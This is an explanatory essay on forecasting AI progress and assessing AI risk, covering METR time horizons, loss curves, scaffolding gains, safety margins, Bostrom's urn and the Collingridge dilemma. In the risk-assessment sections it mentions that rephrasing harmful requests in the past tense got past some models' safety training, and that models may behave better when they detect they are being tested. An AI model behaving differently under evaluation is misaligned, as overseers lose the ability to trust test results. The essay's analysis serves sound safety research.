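A forecaster who had done the same in June 2024, drawing a line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have predicted about 136 for June 2026. Reasoning models arrived between those dates, and the prediction would have been more than 26 points too low, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

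METR measures the time horizons of AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When METR published the trend in March 2025, the best models' horizon was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months. Megan Kinniment, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that she had not expected such a clear exponential trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. At the old rate, the horizon would have been about 7 hours by then. The comparison is rough because METR had also switched to harder tasks.

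The slope of this trend is better established than its height. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that plausible horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

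### Do many small advances average out?

One reason for a smooth total could be that it adds up many separate gains. Suppose each advance improves a system by an average amount *g*, give or take *g*. A forecast of one advance is then off by about 100 percent. If *n* advances are independent, the typical error in their total, as a share of the total, is

1/√n

so a forecast of a hundred advances is off by about 10 percent.

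The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fits this description. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and spring 2026. They did so in 82 recorded steps, a 33-fold speed-up that averages 4.4 percent a step. Two of the most active contestants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which the record does not include.

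Averaging across many innovations probably explains why the trend is so smooth between breaks, but it doesn't help predict the breaks. A single innovation can still steepen the trend, as trained reasoning did. Models without it kept improving by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, less than half the rate of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues also traced 88 percent of a decade's efficiency gains to two innovations.

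### Does steadily growing compute drive the gains?

Companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, so the compute they use tends to grow steadily. If capabilities depend mainly on compute, they should grow steadily too, whichever ideas researchers have. Scale-dependent innovations also support this explanation, because one old invention keeps producing gains as compute grows. If the explanation is right, a trend should speed up or slow down when compute growth does.

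Two findings from 2026 count against the idea that growing compute explains the smooth trends, at least for the compute used in final training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a German-language news report, METR was convinced that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought AI's own contribution to research might account for 80 percent of the acceleration, though it called that figure uncertain.

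Growth in compute for experiments and in research spending may well be what keeps AI trends going. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration in AI progress. Their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. If these inputs do sustain the trend, a forecaster has to predict research budgets as well as chips.

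### Is the trend in the data or in the choice of measure?

People draw trend lines after seeing the data, and they choose what to measure. There are hundreds of ways to score a language model, and a chart with a clean line is more likely to become famous than a messy one. If this selection were the whole explanation, famous trends would fail soon after publication, and different measures would give conflicting results.

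METR's trend has held up reasonably well. Time horizons kept growing exponentially after March 2025, though faster than METR had projected. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four leading models of 2025 reached the projected task lengths one to three months early.

Epoch AI looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three of the four measures it checked. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggested that companies may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. A smooth trend on a popular benchmark may therefore partly reflect what companies train for.

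Plotting only the best model at each moment also hides breaks in the trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split Epoch AI's index by company and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Because OpenAI led after the first change and Anthropic caught up after the second, the industry's trend looks steadier than either company's. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If so, AI's help with research would explain less of Anthropic's gain.

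All three explanations seem partly right. For a forecaster, they differ in what to watch for: an unusually large innovation, a change in research spending, or a change in what companies train their models to do.

### What the loss curve left out

AI companies have tracked loss longer than any other measure. OpenAI published its record in November 2026 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to use loss as a shared measure and agree limits on it. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The table puts OpenAI's figures next to the scores Kaplan gave the same models on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as ITHome reports them.

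| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score | Ability that Pachocki connects with that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – | Useful written reasoning |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| Models of 2026 | Below 0.8 | – | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
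| A later model of 2026 | About 0.76 | – | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | – | Unknown |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss, which measures error in predicting text, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 126 to 153. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores on the index span 22 points because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

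Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but takes about eleven months at the new one.

Steady growth in compute cannot explain this on its own. Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction every year. For example, if compute quadruples annually and *α* is 0.1, the gap shrinks by 13 percent a year. Each year's fall is therefore smaller than the last, so the curve should have been flattening.

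Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI systems doing research. The forum commenter gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks this ordinary explanation should be the default. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once and used the compute it had in reserve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test text is small. OpenAI's own account is close to gw's, and both imply that the flat years before 2026 included progress that had not yet reached a finished model.

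This affects any attempt to predict when the next surprise will come. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A forecaster would have to choose between the two rates before learning which one still holds, and would still not know what a model at 0.70 can do.

### The mathematical results of 2026

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Solutions then began to appear one after another in a single chat thread. By November 2026 the burst had reached some of the most famous open problems, and that month people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that Anthropic and OpenAI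 had also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

Mowshowitz questions whether the lower loss caused the mathematical results at all, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki considers a similar burst plausible in pretraining research as soon as 2027, but he is reasoning by analogy with mathematics, and he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments.

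### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models were close to useless at a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion weights, when their accuracy jumped.

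In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the score is

p^L

If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are correct, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its expected score is 0.1 percent when *p* is 0.5, about 11 percent when *p* is 0.8, and 60 percent when *p* is 0.95. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two strict ways of scoring. Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with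 partial credit turned the jump into a gradual rise.

Their argument explains many of the jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. People who use a calculator want the whole answer to be right, so the score that jumps is often the one that matters. To predict the jump, a forecaster would need to know the smooth measure, its trend and the level at which the system becomes useful, and forecasters usually learn that level only afterwards. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain value, even with gradual scoring.

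The same arithmetic applies to proofs on a larger scale. If a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 95 percent of steps right will complete it 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the model will complete it 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. Real models can check their work and go back, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a burst of theorems could follow in a similar way from steady progress that researchers were already measuring.

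### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The experts in AI gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. Four related questions are a small sample, but both groups underestimated progress on them.

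The institute has since set up a standing panel of several hundred experts. In 2025 the typical panel member put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 60 percent. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved the following year. An early solution doesn't contradict the forecast, but the panel had clearly expected it to take much longer.

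AI researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. In a 2022 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, that date was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. That sounds like nearly the same question, but the date was 2116. Because the change in wording moved the date by 69 years, the answers contain little information about when either will happen.

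Forecasters who follow trends closely have made errors in both directions. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. The doubling time did fall to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024, but there were no very large jumps. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate for Anthropic turned out to be about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

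Extrapolating recent trends has so far predicted AI progress better than the intuition of superforecasters or surveys. Its errors cluster around breaks in the trend, and most of those breaks were towards faster progress than the trend implied. It also works only for quantities that somebody is already measuring. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the early example that in 2013 someone could have extrapolated scores on a speech recognition test to 2015, but that chart would not have shown that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

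### Benchmarks and real work

Naam accepts that the well-known trends are accurate for benchmarks but denies that they describe real work. By a common rule of thumb, a five-point gain on Epoch AI's index corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent reliability. Naam compared estimates of this kind with data OpenAI and Google had published on tasks their own staff gave to AI systems. At 80 percent reliability, the systems managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

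He blames the way people build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to mark the answers, so benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. METR's estimates also use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. METR's own *Notes* support him on one point, reporting that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

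A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on benchmarks, it would lag by about 18 months, and the benchmark trend would still give useful early warning. So the disagreement is about whether performance on real work is improving more slowly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped curve, the length of task that the agents complete at a given success rate doubled every two and a half to five months, depending on which month's curve one uses. That range includes METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

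The slower growth that Naam reports can also be real. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones, so the agents gained most where they were weakest. Naam's 80 percent standard depends on very short tasks, where there was less room to improve and where a vague request or a broken tool does proportionally more damage. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

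The standard that matters depends on how easily people can recognise a failure. An engineer who must read every line of an agent's code needs it to be right nearly every time, so for that engineer the benchmark trends overstate what AI can do. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can throw away ninety-nine bad attempts and keep the one that works. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 of them have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one proof. Where failures are this easy to recognise, a system can start making discoveries while its reliability on ordinary work still looks poor.

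## How should AI risks be assessed when future inventions are unknown?

Criminals can also use an unreliable AI system if they can recognise when it has succeeded, so AI companies look for specific dangerous abilities before they release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, describes the usual method. A developer lists dangerous abilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and uses the results to make decisions about development and release. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares the two groups' success rates.

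The method needs a complete list of threats, tests that bring out everything the model can do, and a model that does not change after testing. Unforeseen inventions undermine all three requirements. For instance, nobody can list a threat that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Bengio and colleagues note that testers cannot anticipate every failure even for known threats. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

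Testing abilities one at a time also misses what they make possible together. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes researchers who connected GPT-4 to the web and to a robot that handles liquids. When asked to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the code for the robot. Neither the model nor the robot could have done this alone. The number of possible combinations also grows too fast to test them all.

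### What people add after release

A company or its customers may give a system new tools or responsibilities after its assessment, which makes the earlier findings incomplete, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Davidson and colleagues tried to measure how much such additions help. They sorted them into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser
- prompts, such as worked examples
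- scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps or coordinates several copies of it
- ways of choosing among many candidate answers
- better data for further training

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compares techniques applied after a model's initial training by estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. GPT-3.5 inside an agent program beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test, though the agent used about 80 times as much compute to answer.

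Most of the additions improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the further training they required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000, and the cheapest additions, at 0.01 percent, would cost about $5,000. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model.

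These estimates are rough, partly because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which tend to report the benchmarks that make a new method look best. A gain can also look huge because extra training compute hardly helps on that test, as in one of their calculations, which gave a 1.2-million-fold gain.

They suspected that changes aimed at the same task improve performance less in combination than the sum of their separate gains, but had too little data to check. In one of their examples, six changes to AlphaCode, a programming system, raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, and two of the six accounted for the whole rise. But its developers added the changes in only one order, so nobody can tell whether those two would have worked without the earlier ones.

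### How large is the gap now?

For programming, the gap between weak and strong scaffolds seems to have narrowed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores for the same models under different scaffolds. Depending on the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of a set of software problems, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The odds of success with the best scaffold were 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, and 1.3 times for the newer ones. The second figure mixes two models and covers fewer scaffolds, so the gap may have narrowed less than this comparison suggests.

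METR's time horizons also seem to depend little on the token budget or scaffold. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its result. According to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the companies' own scaffolds did not do significantly better than METR's.

Scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three scaffolds. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Someone who can recognise success could therefore make up to 40 times as many attempts with the same number of tokens by choosing the more efficient scaffold.

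The gap is much larger on less familiar work. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated workplaces. When the agents had no instructions for their tools, 39 to 65 percent of runs ended within three steps. With instructions and a general prompt, the five best models completed 53 to 63 percent of the tasks. The tool instructions also made unsafe actions more common, though the general prompt counteracted this. This kind of gap matters more for assessing dangerous abilities than the one in programming, because companies have spent years improving scaffolds for programmers and much less time on the tasks an attacker might attempt.

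Using the best available scaffold doesn't fix this either. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The model solved 147 with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one of the five, so the paper concludes that the best scaffold alone missed a fifth of the problems the model could solve. GPT-4o is an old model, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

There is some evidence that scaffolding cannot extend a model's abilities very far. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared giving a model an improved scaffold with keeping an ordinary scaffold and either using a larger model or letting the same model reason for longer. On two benchmarks, the improved scaffolds matched or beat these alternatives overall, but not on the hardest problems. If this holds generally, scaffolding mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

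Published results also lag behind what the best systems can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. The typical paper's conditions were 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time of testing, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold left the ranking of models roughly the same but made their exact scores harder to predict. A risk assessor needs the exact score to compare with a danger level, while a customer choosing between models needs only the ranking.

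Safety scores also depend on how a model is used. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that when software split a task into pieces and merged the results, models' scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1 to 38 percentage points. The smallest drop amounts to one extra failure in every 100 uses, and the largest to one in every two or three. The paper therefore recommends publishing a separate safety score for each way of using a model.

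### Safety margins

Assessors can allow for unknown future additions to a model by setting an alert level somewhat below the dangerous level of ability and acting when a model reaches it. Davidson and colleagues describe the rule that Anthropic set in 2023. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and it reached the alert level if it passed at least half of the tasks.

A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has odds of one to nine, so an addition would have to improve those odds ninefold before the model succeeded half the time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that rose from 33 to 62.2 percent with a better setup, a 3.3-fold improvement in the odds. Anthropic's margin would have covered one improvement of that size but not two in a row. Testers also need to run enough attempts, because a model with a true success rate of 10 percent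 needs 29 to have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

If a company keeps training its models between tests, the margin must cover that progress too:

alert level = dangerous level ÷ (growth before the next test × gain from additions)

If a time horizon of 64 hours would be dangerous, and a model's horizon could double through additions and double again through training before the next test, the alert level should be 16 hours. A company that tested every seven months and relied on METR's old doubling time of seven months would have allowed for one doubling from training. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, training would have produced nearly two, using up almost all of the allowance for additions.

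*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to test more often, or adjust its alert level, if progress exceeds its "safety buffer". The review gave the developer only 25 percent for explaining how it allows for later additions, partly because the developer did not say which ones it had considered.

The margin should also depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues argue that a company may need a smaller margin if it can watch how customers use its model and cut off risky uses. It cannot do this once the weights are published or stolen, and the margin would then have to cover every improvement anyone makes later. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* argues that risk assessments of models whose weights are public or stolen should include a forecast of these improvements.

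A safety margin protects only against stronger versions of the abilities that testers measure, not against unexpected ones like the mathematical abilities of 2026. Systems that assessors judge safe individually may also be unsafe when they work together.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether some future invention might be disastrous however carefully people assess it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back.

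For example, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments could not have kept the secret forever or removed all the materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but Szilard could not have known this when he had the idea.

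Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and at cooperation between states. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

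If each invention has a small chance *p* of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in *n* inventions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance *p* that an invention is a black ball is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one black ball in 1,000 inventions is 63 percent. We can't conclude from history that *p* is small enough to ignore. Even if none of the roughly 190 major inventions on Potter's list was a black ball, *p* could still be as high as 1.6 percent. But we can't conclude from history that *p* is above zero either, and believing in the hypothesis could lead to harmful mistakes, since the remedies Bostrom considers include constant surveillance of everybody.

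The urn metaphor also leaves out recombination. A harmless invention can become dangerous when somebody combines it with a later one, so an assessment made when the invention first appears may need revising years later.

### Speeding up defences

Bostrom favours differential technological development, which he proposed in 2002 and which means slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks this could help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a vaccine that arrives before a new disease is much more useful than one that arrives ten years later.

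He admits that the strategy makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore imagines that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that some are tied together with strings, so that pulling out one pulls out others.

People can follow the strategy without predicting how an invention will work, because they can often describe a technology by the job it will do, as with the transistor. For example, a better way to detect disease outbreaks would mostly help defenders, whichever method succeeds. Bostrom's clearest example of a technology to avoid is a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers, which would make nuclear weapons easier to build and, at best, make nuclear power slightly cheaper.

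How much foresight the strategy needs depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a project has a probability *q* of mainly helping defenders, and that speeding up a dangerous technology does *k* times as much harm as speeding up a protective one does good. Funding the project then helps on average only if

q > k/(1 + k)

The funder needs to be right more than half the time if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and more than 75 percent of the time if a mistake does three times as much harm.

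Disease monitoring and uranium enrichment probably pass this test, but many AI projects may not. Learning from human preferences was partly a safety project, but it became an ingredient of ChatGPT, which led to much more investment in AI. Tools that find software flaws help both the people who fix those flaws and the people who exploit them. Bengio and colleagues report that defensive research can shift the balance between attack and defence unpredictably. So the strategy works best where a technology's likely use is obvious. Bostrom says it fails where attack keeps the advantage however far technology develops.

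### Does uncertainty justify more precaution?

Many people who worry about AI think its unpredictability makes precaution more important, because unknown inventions widen the range of possible outcomes. Suppose society can cope with AI abilities up to a level of 12. If AI is certain to reach 10, there is no disaster. If it is equally likely to reach 5 or 15, the average is still 10, but the chance of disaster is 50 percent. This argument works only if society can cope with the expected outcome. If society could cope only with abilities up to 8, the wider range would reduce the chance of disaster from 100 percent to 50 percent.

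Bostrom also argues that risk estimates should allow for errors in the analysis itself. If an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility of error.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that nobody can calculate the chance that an analysis is wrong, so such figures are guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can base a probability of human extinction from AI only on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction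 from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The experts' upper estimates were at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower estimates.

A good track record doesn't help either, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts for a common scoring method to show that this forecaster is worse.

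They object to using these numbers to justify costly restrictions on AI, but they think people can usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects. They think governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because restrictions would probably increase the risk.

The essay's weak point is its confidence that restrictions would increase the risk. Nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that the uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should do well in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that governments must justify limits on people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. But they also accept that concrete evidence of an existential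 risk may come too late, which is the most severe form of the evidence dilemma.

Their advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone, also looks weaker now, because the superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results less accurately. But that is little evidence of who is right about extinction.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because people can check whose forecasts were right. People can check forecasts of milestones this way, but not forecasts of extinction. Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepting that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but arguing that analysts can also handle uncertainty in ways other than asking for probabilities.

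One way to find out how much the dispute matters is to ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

The table uses invented figures and a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports of accidents | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% |
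| Much stricter testing | $50 billion | 25% | 2% |
| Halting development for years | $2 trillion | 50% | 40% |

If one group puts the chance of this catastrophe at 3 percent and another at 0.4 percent, both should support the first measure and reject the third, and they disagree only about the second. Bad estimates therefore do little harm when a measure is very cheap, and the most harm when its break-even point lies within the range of reasonable estimates. The method fails if someone counts extinction as an almost infinite loss, because then nearly any measure passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God.

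### What assessors do now

Assessors can plan for several futures without giving each a probability. Bengio and colleagues use OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to AI that matches or surpasses people at intellectual work. In the scenario where recent progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many computer-based professional tasks that would take a person a month. On METR's current trend, AI time horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. Even if real work lagged benchmarks by 18 months, AI would reach that level in early 2029. Scenarios can go out of date within a year, so assessors should check them against new measurements.

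Governments also test models repeatedly. The British government's AI Security Institute has run tests since November 2023, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas doubled every eight months. A series of tests can reveal an acceleration that a single test before release would miss. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave better during tests.

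Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, or that are too rare to show up in tests. If a system does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 test runs have about a 1 percent chance of showing it. If 100 million people each use the system once, it will happen about 1,000 times. But the reports come only after the harm, so they are useful for frequent, limited harms and nearly useless for a "black ball", an invention that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

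When nobody can describe a danger in advance, assessors can still ask how well society would cope with an attack or accident, whatever its cause. Bengio and colleagues call this ability resilience, and their examples of measures that build it include disease surveillance, vaccine stockpiles and offline backups of computer systems. A backup helps whether an attacker used a known method or a new one. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harms from AI.

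Researchers also cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular abilities, or how benchmark scores translate into real-world effects. They know little about how far AI will speed up its own development, how common and severe new risks are, or whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises. Companies have some of the missing evidence, such as the safety problems they found during development, but keep much of it private.

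## When should governments act on AI if they cannot see what is coming?

A government that cannot foresee AI inventions can make rules before they arrive or wait until it knows what they do, and either choice can go badly wrong. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, and this is rarely possible.

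Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about these harms, but so many other things depend on cars that changing cars means changing many other technologies too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

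If governments wait to act on AI, they can learn more about its effects, but it may also become harder to change. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and those same steps make it hard to change. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. The number of users probably overstates how entrenched AI is, though, because a person can give up a chatbot much more easily than a city can rebuild its roads.

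### Keeping decisions correctable

Following Popper, Collingridge held that people choose technologies without knowing the consequences, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they undo it. He thought keeping several options open amounted to the same advice.

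Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how Collingridge applied this to high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such projects can be cheap to run if everything goes to plan, but mistakes take years to correct.

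By these signs, leading AI systems are a mixed case. They need very expensive training runs and specialised data centres, but a company can withdraw or change a model quickly unless its weights are public. Collingridge's advice therefore counts most strongly against publishing a model's weights.

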